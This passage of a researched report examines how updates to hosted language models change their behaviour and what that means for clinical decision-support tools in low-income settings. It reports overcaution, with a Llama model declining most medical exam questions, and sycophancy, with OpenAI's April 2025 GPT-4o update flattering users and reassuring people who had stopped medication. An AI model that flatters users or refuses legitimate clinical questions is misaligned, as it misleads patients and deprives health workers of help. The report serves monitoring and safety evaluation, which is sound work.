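The hosts' changes are also only suspected. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the companies about earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 alarms came from free versions of models whose paid versions also changed, so they are probably not separate events. In another case, at Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, which looks like a superficial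 adjustment to how the software splits words. The study concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive. It has strong evidence that outputs changed, but its evidence that companies did not disclose the changes comes largely from those few replies.

The method also cannot monitor most services, because they do not return log probabilities. OpenRouter is a gateway that lets developers use models from more than 60 companies. Of the 710 endpoints there that answered a test request, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Neither Anthropic nor Google is among the ten companies in the study. Access can also be lost. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own API.

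### Methods that need only the text

The test by Gao and colleagues works on any service, because it reads only the answers. The monitor collects answers to a set of prompts in both periods and measures how alike they are:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the first period, y and y′ are two from the second, E is an average over many pairs, and k measures similarity. A simple k counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. If old answers resemble new ones as closely as they resemble each other, the three terms cancel and the result is close to zero. If the model has changed, answers from different periods are less alike than answers from the same period, and the result rises.

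A clinic could run Gao and colleagues' test on its own malaria and pneumonia questions, which are more relevant than the letter "x". The drawback is cost, since one round in Chauvin and colleagues' comparison used 25 prompts with answers of 50 tokens each. The test still missed many small changes, but Chauvin and colleagues were assessing a rival to their own method on changes they had deliberately made hard to find. The test would presumably do better at detecting that a host had switched to a different model entirely.

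Repeating an ordinary benchmark costs even more. A volunteer project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to get most of the sensitivity of log probabilities from text alone. They look for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are tied, which they call border inputs. Suppose two tokens are tied at 50% each and an update raises one token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises to 50.25%, a change too small to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a prompt that used to produce two different answers now almost always produces the same one. If one token was already far ahead, the model picks it both before and after the update, and the monitor detects no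 change. The paper proves more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal available to the best possible test grows without limit for almost any change if the top tokens are tied, and vanishes if they are not.

Limited numerical precision and noise on busy servers make exact ties between a model's top answers fairly common in practice, though in theory they should be extremely rare. To find them, the monitor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any that give more than one answer, which are called border inputs. The team found at least one on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how thoroughly it searched. The monitor then samples each of five border inputs 50 times as a reference, and three times at every later check. If a prompt is still evenly tied, all three answers will agree a quarter of the time by chance, so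 relying on a single prompt would cause frequent false alarms. Using five prompts reduces them, and in the field the team counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

This method scored 0.90 on a similar set of altered models and cost $2.20 a year. The closest method that also reads only text, a temperature-zero version of Gao and colleagues' test, cost $67 to reach 0.88.

In a 23-day trial early in 2026, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. The best confirmation that any of these methods has is for one of these changes, which the host, Together AI, recorded in its public changelog on 29 January. It had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The monitor had detected a real substitution, but the update was not silent, because the host had published it. A monitor cannot tell announced changes from unannounced ones, so someone still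 has to read the changelogs.

Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The difference does not show that changes are becoming more frequent, because the trial was short and used different endpoints and a different threshold.

Reasoning models are harder to monitor because they write out their reasoning before they answer. The team had to pay for that reasoning at every check on some endpoints. The method failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints, where the service hid the reasoning. Penda may face this problem if it moves to GPT-6 Luna.

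### Three faults at Anthropic

Monitors can observe a service only from outside. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (September 2025) describes a series of changes from the inside. Anthropic had not intended to alter the models, and all three faults were in the infrastructure around them.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change meant to spread the load sent more requests to those servers, and in the worst hour of 31 August they received 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first message went to a wrong server, the follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

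The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on some of the servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. The third arose when new code for choosing tokens exposed an old bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. The bug sometimes excluded the most likely token, and the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

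Foreign characters in an English sentence are easy to see, but a missing token could be more dangerous in a health tool. If the most likely next token was the correct number of millilitres and it was missing, the model would have produced a less likely number in a sentence that looked normal. This risk is plausible, but Anthropic does not mention any medical error in its account.

Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the Claude API among the services these faults affected. Pinning a model version would not have protected a deployer, because it fixes only the weights. Exposure varied widely by host. The misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud, and the other two faults did not affect either platform.

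Anthropic made the first fixes about a month after the first fault appeared. Its own benchmarks did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Each fault produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints seemed contradictory. Detailed reports from users eventually helped the company find the causes. InfoQ quotes software engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", the small automatic checks that programmers normally write for each piece of code.

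An outside monitor would probably have missed the problem in its first weeks as well. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a monitor that sends one request an hour reaches a wrong server about once every five days, and a single odd reading is hard to notice in a daily average. At the same 0.8% rate, a health tool as busy as Penda's AI Consult, with 8,000 calls a day, would have had about 64 of them misrouted daily.

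Something similar happened in Claude Code in the spring of 2026, although this time the API was not affected. Besides the lower reasoning effort, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a hidden instruction to write more briefly. Weeks of internal testing found no problem with the instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed that it had lowered two models' performance by 3% on one measure. A host or vendor that added a similar instruction to a health tool, to keep text messages short, might make the tool less accurate without noticing.

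### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI's best-known faulty update was a deliberate change that unintentionally made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and praised them whether or not they were right. The company rolled out the update, a new version of GPT-4o, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

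OpenAI attributes the behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that ChatGPT users had given a thumbs-up. People tend to like being agreed with, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of early users liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release. OpenAI "didn't proactively announce" the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It was one of several major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, all under the same name. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

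Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that the chatbot reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication. Such reassurance could be dangerous for someone being treated for HIV or tuberculosis. The article does not report any resulting harm.

Health tools that used the API may have received this version, depending on which of GPT-4o's several names they called. OpenAI's long account and its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mention only ChatGPT. According to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, the ordinary alias gpt-4o pointed to the August 2024 snapshot, so tools that used this alias or a dated snapshot should have been unaffected. OpenAI's documentation describes another alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, as pointing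 to whichever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using at the time. Tools that called it very probably got the flattering version for those few days, but this is an inference from the documentation that OpenAI has not confirmed.

A month earlier, the developer and blogger Willison (2025) had called that alias "risky to build software against" because it tended to change without warning. Deployers also could not pin it to a fixed version, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* lists no dated snapshot for it. Its successor, chat-latest, works the same way. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* warns that the underlying snapshot "will be regularly updated", and when OpenAI updated the snapshot on 7 October 2026, the company again recommended other models for production use.

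Penda uses the API, so the flattering version probably did not affect its patients' records. But a nurse or patient who typed a question into ChatGPT on their phone that weekend would have received that version.

### What an alarm cannot tell a clinic

When a monitor raises an alarm, a clinic knows that the service has probably changed, but not whether the host installed new chips, compressed the model or replaced it, or whether the advice is now worse. The new version may well be better. The size of S is little help, because the formula counts every candidate token equally. Changes in tokens that the model would almost never choose can make S large, and S might be small even when probability has shifted between two likely doses.

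A monitor that detects no change does not prove that a service is safe either. Checking the first token after "x" would not reveal that a provider had started blocking questions about abortion drugs, or had removed a malaria guideline from the medical index that a model searches. Chauvin and colleagues also point out that a company could shorten answers at busy times without changing the first token.

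Flattery is especially hard to catch this way because it may appear only after several messages. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in consumer chatbots that people use for health advice. They wrote conversations for simulated patients with different backgrounds and beliefs, drawing on established questionnaires about vaccination and reproductive health. The chatbots gave stable answers to plain factual questions, which hid the flattery that emerged as a conversation went on. The models also changed during the study without any version identifier that the team could trace, so nobody could reliably repeat the tests.

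None of these monitoring studies looked at medical answers or at patients. To find out whether a change has made a health tool worse, clinicians have to grade the old and new versions' answers to the same clinical questions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou made a similar comparison in 2023, testing two versions of ChatGPT on general tasks. A deployer can compare versions this way only if it saved the old version's answers or can still use that version.

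## What happens when old and new versions answer the same questions

Suppose a clinic keeps 1,000 past cases for which senior doctors have agreed on the right advice, and runs its tool on them with two versions of a model. The old version gets 850 right and the new one gets 900, but the two do not fail on the same cases. The results in this invented example break down as follows.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
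|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The 40 cases that went from right to wrong are negative flips. Their share of all cases, here 4%, is the negative flip rate. Another 90 cases, or 9%, went from wrong to right, and the difference between these two percentages is the five-point rise in accuracy.

The accuracy scores show only the difference between gains and losses. The same five-point rise could come from 50 gains and no losses, or from 150 gains and 100 losses if the new version fixed every old error and made 100 new ones. The negative flip rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 10%, and it can be found only by comparing the two versions case by case.

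An average also weights every case equally. If the 90 gains are mostly colds and rashes, and the 40 losses include feverish infants who need hospital care, the more accurate version could be worse for patients.

Researchers divide by different totals when they calculate flip rates, so published rates may not be directly comparable. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the number of cases the old version got right. By that definition, the rate in the example is 40 out of 850, or 4.7%.

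### Why familiar errors do less damage

People who use a tool for months learn where it goes wrong. A clinical officer might find that its advice is often poor on rashes but nearly always sound on fever, and so check its advice on rashes more carefully. An update can make that knowledge out of date.

In the example, suppose the officers have learned to catch two-thirds of the old version's 150 errors, so 50 reach patients. After the update, 60 of the familiar errors remain, and the officers miss 20 of them. If they also miss all 40 new errors, which occur where the tool had always been right, 60 errors reach patients. The clinic's decisions have become worse even though the tool now makes 100 errors instead of 150.

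With less experienced staff, the update would have reduced the number of errors that got through. If the officers had caught only half of the old errors, 75 would have got through before the update and 70 after it. The break-even point is a catch rate of about 56%. Above that rate, more errors get through after the update, so the change does the most harm where staff know the tool best. This calculation is pessimistic, since real officers would catch some of the new errors from their own medical knowledge.

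Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested the idea in a web game, described in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). They hired players through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to work with an AI called Marvin to decide whether boxes were defective. For each box, a player could accept Marvin's recommendation or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted would break even on average. To make money, players had to learn where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

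Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, Marvin made no new kinds of errors and now failed only on small blue squares. For others, some of its errors were new. The first kind of update raised players' earnings, while the second lowered them below the earnings of players whose Marvin had never changed.

Before the update, a player who knows when Marvin tends to be wrong accepts 80 good recommendations over 100 boxes and earns $3.20. In the worst case, all 15 of the updated Marvin's errors fall among the boxes where the player has learned to trust it. A player who still accepts those 80 recommendations then earns $2.60 on 65 boxes and loses $2.40 on the other 15, for a net gain of 20 cents.

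Players' earnings recovered as they learned the new pattern, but the game told them after every box whether they had been right. A clinical officer may never hear what happened to a child who went home, so relearning could take much longer in a clinic, if it happens at all. But a clinical officer can judge a diagnosis independently, while Bansal and colleagues designed the game so that nobody could become an expert on boxes. The community health workers who used ASHABot resemble the players more in this respect, because they came to treat the assistant as an authority, but like the clinical officer they get no instant feedback.

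The team also checked whether ordinary retraining preserves a model's right answers. They trained simple prediction models on 200 examples and then again on 5,000. For deaths in hospital, one type of model improved from 0.68 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork. Yet the retrained version kept only 40% of the answers that the first version had got right. In the other five comparisons, the retrained version kept between 53% and 76%. (In the invented clinic, the figure is 95%.)

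Bansal and colleagues found that developers can do better by changing the quantity that training minimises:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty for new errors

The penalty applies only to cases that the old version got right, and λ sets its weight. A modest weight preserved more of the old version's correct answers with little loss of accuracy, but a heavy one made the new model less accurate. Only the organisation that trains the model can add this penalty, so OpenAI could consider it for a successor to GPT-4o, but Penda could not.

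### Flips between versions of language models

The models in the box game and the hospital data were far simpler than a language model. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, measured negative flips between successive versions of small open-weight language models. They fine-tuned the old and new versions on the same task in the same way, then compared the two versions' answers one by one. The last column below shows negative flips as a share of the old version's right answers.

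| Update | Task | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flip rate | Old right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | Language understanding | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | Language understanding | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 4% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | Language understanding | 32.4% | 69.8% | 2.5% | 8% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | School mathematics | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
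| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | School mathematics | 3.4% | 30.0% | 2.0% | 59% |

In the first row, accuracy hardly moved, because the one question in ten that went from right to wrong was offset by slightly more that went the other way. A developer who looked only at the scores would miss these changes. Right-to-wrong flips were generally rarer where the new model was much better, partly because a model that is nearly always right gets few questions wrong. A low flip rate can also be misleading. In the last row, only 2% of all questions flipped, but they made up most of the questions Phi 1 had answered correctly.

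Echterhoff and colleagues also count questions that both versions get wrong in different ways. These changes don't affect accuracy scores, but they might matter to a clinic. Staff who know that a tool overdiagnoses pneumonia can discount its warnings. If the next version tends to miss pneumonia instead, it could have the same score but be much more dangerous when used by staff who still discount its warnings.

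Most health chatbots write free text, which is harder to mark as right or wrong. When Llama 1 and Llama 2 summarised the same conversations, Llama 2 scored slightly higher on average for word overlap with human summaries, but 49% of its summaries scored lower than Llama 1's. That figure counts drops of any size, so many were probably trivial. For medical advice, clinicians would have to decide how much worse an answer must be to count as a flip.

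Echterhoff and colleagues reduced the flips by training the new model further, steering it towards the old model's answers where the new model made mistakes. For the Llama update in the first row, the negative flip rate fell from 10.3% to 6.1%. The method requires access to the models' weights, so a deployer that pays to use GPT-4o cannot apply it.

Newer models still get some questions wrong that older versions got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a search result answers a query. The regression rate was 22.6% when moving from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0. It was only 6.7% from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 with one prompt, but a second prompt gave much higher rates for nearly every model family. Because the rate depends on the prompt as well as the models, a clinic cannot safely assume that another clinic's rate applies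 to its own system.

Going back to the older version also introduced errors. Llama 3 was wrong on 21.8% of the questions that Llama 3.1 had judged correctly. If a clinic reverses a bad update after six months, its staff may already have learned to rely on the new version.

A deployer who could tell in advance which answers were likely to flip could save a lot of work by testing only those. *No Universal Signal* looked for warning signs in the signals available while a model answers, but found none that worked universally.

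### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known comparison of versions, though its models are no longer current. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. On 1,000 questions asking whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what random guessing would achieve, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

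The study compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered under separate, dated names. A developer who had pinned the March snapshot would have kept it until OpenAI retired it. The results show how much two versions under one brand can differ. People often cite the study as proof of silent updates, but it does not establish that OpenAI altered a model without disclosing it.

The prompt asked the model to think step by step. In March, GPT-4 usually did so, in answers that averaged 638 characters. In June, it skipped the steps and typically wrote just "[No]". It classified almost every number as composite (not prime), and because half of them were, it scored about 51%.

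The first version of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* asked only about prime numbers and reported a larger fall in accuracy, from 97.6% to 2.4%. A critique of that version, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite". Even when the March model listed possible divisors, it did not check them. The critics concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but its ability, which was poor in both months, had not.

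The 84% in the later version of the study includes composites, but it does not refute the critics' main point. The researchers drew these from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, while the critics had excluded numbers with small factors. The March version could recognise an even number as composite, so it probably had some skill on easy cases that the June version failed to use. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse.

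A change in behaviour can still stop a tool from working. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the programs passed their tests, so the code itself had improved. In another test, the prompt asked for a yes or no in square brackets. GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, when it capitalised the first letter. If a record system expects the word "red" and receives "Red", an alert might never appear on the officer's screen, even if the medical reasoning behind it is good.

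Updates can also fix this kind of fault. On questions that required several searches of Wikipedia, the share of GPT-4's answers that exactly matched the correct one rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. The March version had often found the answer but written it in a form the surrounding software could not read.

GPT-4's score on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. The negative flip rate, the share of answers that went from right to wrong, was therefore between 4.2% and 8.2%. The lower limit is the size of the fall. The upper limit assumes that all the other changed answers, 4.0% of the total, went from wrong to right and none went from one wrong answer to another.

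Models vary from run to run, so some answers would have differed even without an update. Running each version more than once shows how much of the difference to attribute to the update. Chen and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, but 27% of the opinions differed between versions.

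### Thyroid nodules and Swedish exams

Small thyroid cancers leave doctors much room for disagreement about treatment. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026) gave 12 scenarios to 201 Greek endocrinologists and, in April 2024, to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. In one scenario, a 60-year-old woman has a 7 mm cancer and no sign that it has spread. The options ranged from monitoring the cancer to removing the whole thyroid. The guidelines favoured monitoring, but 47% of the doctors chose to remove the whole thyroid.

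Eleven months later, the researchers gave the chatbots the same prompt again. Gemini changed its answer in seven of the 12 scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some changes brought answers closer to the guidelines and others took them further away. Overall, the number of answers that matched the guidelines rose slightly, from eight to ten each for ChatGPT and Copilot and from five to six for Gemini.

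The study cannot show how much of this came from updates. Gemini had moved from version 1.0 Pro to 2.5 Pro, so changes in its answers are unsurprising. Effraimidis and colleagues list only one model version each for ChatGPT and Copilot. Each chatbot apparently answered once on each date, so some of the differences may be the ordinary variation that Chen and colleagues measured with repeat runs. A changed answer was not always worse, because the guidelines accepted two options in five of the scenarios. Effraimidis and colleagues also tested the consumer chatbots, not the API.

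*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) tested named models on far more questions. The table gives the models' scores on three sets of multiple-choice questions in Swedish.

| Model | Doctors' exam (535 questions) | Emergency medicine (464) | General practice (666) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.1% | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.0% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
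| Claude 3.5 (July) | 83.7% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Claude 3.5 (October) | 86.0% | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 84.3% | 93.3% | 94.6% |
| o3 | 87.7% | 94.8% | 97.0% |

GPT-4o answered 22 more questions correctly than GPT-4 Turbo on the doctors' exam, but 12 fewer on emergency medicine and 28 fewer on general practice. By a rough calculation, chance could explain the gap in emergency medicine but would not easily explain the one in general practice. The October version of Claude 3.5 shows the same pattern compared with the July version. In each pair, a hospital that chose by scores on the doctors' exam would have picked the model that was weaker in general practice, the subject closest to the work of a primary care clinic.

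These are net figures. GPT-4o must have missed at least 28 general practice questions that GPT-4 Turbo had answered correctly, and it may have missed more while correctly answering others that GPT-4 Turbo had missed.

The benchmark rejects any answer that lacks its label, such as "a)", and missing labels were the most common error across the models. Some of GPT-4o's lower scores may therefore reflect formatting rather than medical knowledge. Moëll and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that an unexpected format could confuse staff in an emergency.

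The largest drop in score occurred because the newer model was more cautious. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 41.7% on the doctors' exam, and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 6.4%. The new version declined to answer 74% of the questions and advised the user to see a medical professional. That advice is sensible for a member of the public in Stockholm, but a tool that behaved this way would be nearly useless in a village where the person asking is the only health worker.

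Before-and-after tests can also miss a problem that comes and goes. Wiese (2026), in *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, sent 240 fixed prompts to three AI services every week for ten weeks. Three trained people scored each answer's correctness from 0 to 5 without knowing which service had produced it. One service stayed stable and one improved steadily. The third became markedly worse around the sixth and seventh weeks. It also became less consistent on a fixed set of policy-sensitive questions, but regained most of that consistency by the tenth week. A clinic that tested it only in the first and last weeks might have noticed little.

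The prompts covered general tasks such as summarising and writing code, not medicine. The study could not establish what caused the dip. Wiese does not name the services, so nobody can check the dip against a changelog.

### Newer models usually score higher

In the Swedish results, o3 and GPT-4.1 both beat GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on all three sets of questions, so keeping an old model is not necessarily safer. A clinic that had stayed with GPT-4 Turbo because GPT-4o did worse on general practice would have missed these better models.

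More recently, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, which tested 44 models on 1,173 Chinese reports from three hospitals. The seven tasks ranged from finding errors in a report to recommending follow-up. Among the 24 open-weight models, the most recent group, from April 2026, scored higher overall. But individual models still differed widely, so a recent release date did not guarantee a good result. The overall score averages all seven tasks, so it could hide a decline in one of them.

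This is mostly encouraging for clinics that have to leave GPT-4o. GPT-6 Luna is about two years newer than the last GPT-4o snapshot, and Echterhoff and colleagues found fewer flips where the new model was much better. The negative flip rate also can't exceed the new model's error rate, so if Luna got 97% of a clinic's test cases right, at most 3% could be negative flips. But none of these studies compares GPT-4o with Luna. At 8,000 calls a day, even a 1% negative flip rate would mean about 80 cases daily in which the new version was wrong and the old one would have been right.

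None of the comparisons tested an African or South Asian language, or the treatment guidelines of a low-income country. A gain in Swedish or Chinese does not show that a model has improved in Chichewa or in Hindi mixed with English medical terms. The comparisons also did not measure whether a new version follows local rules in a prompt, such as a country's choice of first-line malaria treatment, more or less closely than the old one.

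To compare the old and new versions, a ministry would need real questions from its own health workers, answers from both versions, and local clinicians to grade those answers against the national guidelines. It can still collect GPT-4o's answers through OpenAI's API until 14 January 2027.

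## What clinic studies and trials show, and what remains when the model is retired

Unlike test questions, Penda's studies of AI Consult can show what happens when a clinician reads the advice and decides whether to follow it, because they tracked real visits. They tested GPT-4o together with one prompt, one record system and about 100 clinicians who were learning to work with the tool. Replacing only the model can still make the other parts of that combination work less well.

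### What Penda built around the model

The first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button, and Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases from the early months and judged none of the responses unsafe. A panel of physicians later reviewed records of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports actively harmful recommendations in 115 of those visits (7.8%). Clinicians' final notes included 67 of these recommendations. In 118 visits, the tool fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes.

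Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two reviews. If 7.8% of responses had been harmful by the quality team's standard, a random sample of 100 would have had about a 3 in 10,000 chance of containing none. The reviewers probably meant different things by "harmful", though Penda may also have changed the model between the reviews. A clinic that compares an old model with a new one needs the same graders and the same definitions, or it may mistake a difference in grading for a difference between the models.

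The second version, from January 2025, checks every visit in the background and returns a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up. Penda sets the boundaries between the colours with definitions and worked examples in the prompt. The examples ensure that missing vital signs trigger a red alert, because a clinician can hardly choose tests without them. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that the tool at first also flagged children's records that lacked a blood pressure reading, which Penda does not routinely take. Penda corrected such faults during the first month. Clinicians gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks, and to 4% to 7% in each later week. A successor model could apply the same examples more strictly or more loosely, and Penda might have to make such corrections again.

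The tool's responses also slowed sharply once many clinicians were using it at the same time, which testing had not revealed. Penda rewrote the code to bring the average response time under three seconds. Penda had earlier tried running the check only when the clinician sent the patient on to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. A more knowledgeable model that takes 20 seconds to respond could cause the same problem by giving its advice too late.

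The record system also requires each answer in a fixed data format so that it can find the colour. In the later trial, Penda capped each answer at 1,024 tokens. If a reasoning model's hidden reasoning counts towards that cap, the answer could stop before it gives the colour. This fault would be easy to find in testing and to fix. A shift in the alert threshold is harder to judge because every answer still looks normal.

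### A hundred more interruptions a day

During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red for at least one part of the notes fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts. It stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians whose alerts the system logged but hid. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Some of what they learned was good medicine, but they probably also learned what GPT-4o tends to flag with this prompt.

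If Penda switched to a stricter model and the share of visits with an early red alert rose from 35% back to 45%, clinicians would have to stop and respond in 100 more visits a day, assuming 1,000 daily visits. Penda would notice quickly, because chance alone moves the daily share by only a percentage point or two. But Penda could not tell from the count whether the extra alerts were right.

If a new model produces more red alerts, the extra ones might well be justified. Physicians who rated the visits found a treatment error in 34% of those where AI Consult's final rating of the treatment was green. But clinicians easily ignore alerts. In the first month, those who could see the alerts left nearly as many red ones unresolved as those who could not, at 35% to 40% of visits in both groups. Penda brought the figure down to 20% by coaching staff, appointing respected colleagues as champions and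 showing clinicians how they ranked against their peers. A burst of alerts that clinicians consider petty could reverse this improvement, even if the new model is better at medicine than the old one.

### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits, but the paper's counts for the two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's announcement lists 20,859 visits in the larger group and the paper lists 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits. The discrepancy does not affect the main results, which come from 5,666 randomly selected visits that physicians rated without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

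The table shows how much less common errors were among clinicians with AI Consult.

| Type of error | First month | Main period (from 1 March) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Choosing tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

In the main period, the tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for about every 14. The first-month figures for diagnosis and treatment are small enough to be due to chance.

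OpenAI names a single model for the whole study, "GPT-4o from August 2024". If that is right, the larger effect in the main period came from faster software, a better prompt and the coaching, not from a better model. The margins of error for the two periods overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, the pattern suggests that much of AI Consult's value comes from things Penda can keep after the model is retired.

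The physicians rated care from written notes, so a tool that reminds clinicians to write more can make care look better than it was. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Penda phoned patients eight days later, and fewer than 40% answered. Among those who did, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

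### The randomised trial

A larger team, Agweyu and colleagues, then ran a trial to test whether AI Consult benefited patients. From 22 April to 16 July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. About half of the officers had the tool. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which officers had used it. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures. Failures included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death.

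Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 means lower odds of treatment failure in the AI group, the opposite of what the raw percentages suggest. This can happen because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients than others, the raw comparison is misleading.

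Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The interval around this adjusted figure runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. Agweyu and colleagues put the range at 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. The trial therefore suggests that a large benefit is unlikely, but a small benefit or a very small harm remains possible.

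Other results were clearer. In 2,000 visits that the family physicians reviewed in depth, officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan as those without it. Savings on antibiotics were about 15 cents a patient, more than the four cents the model cost.

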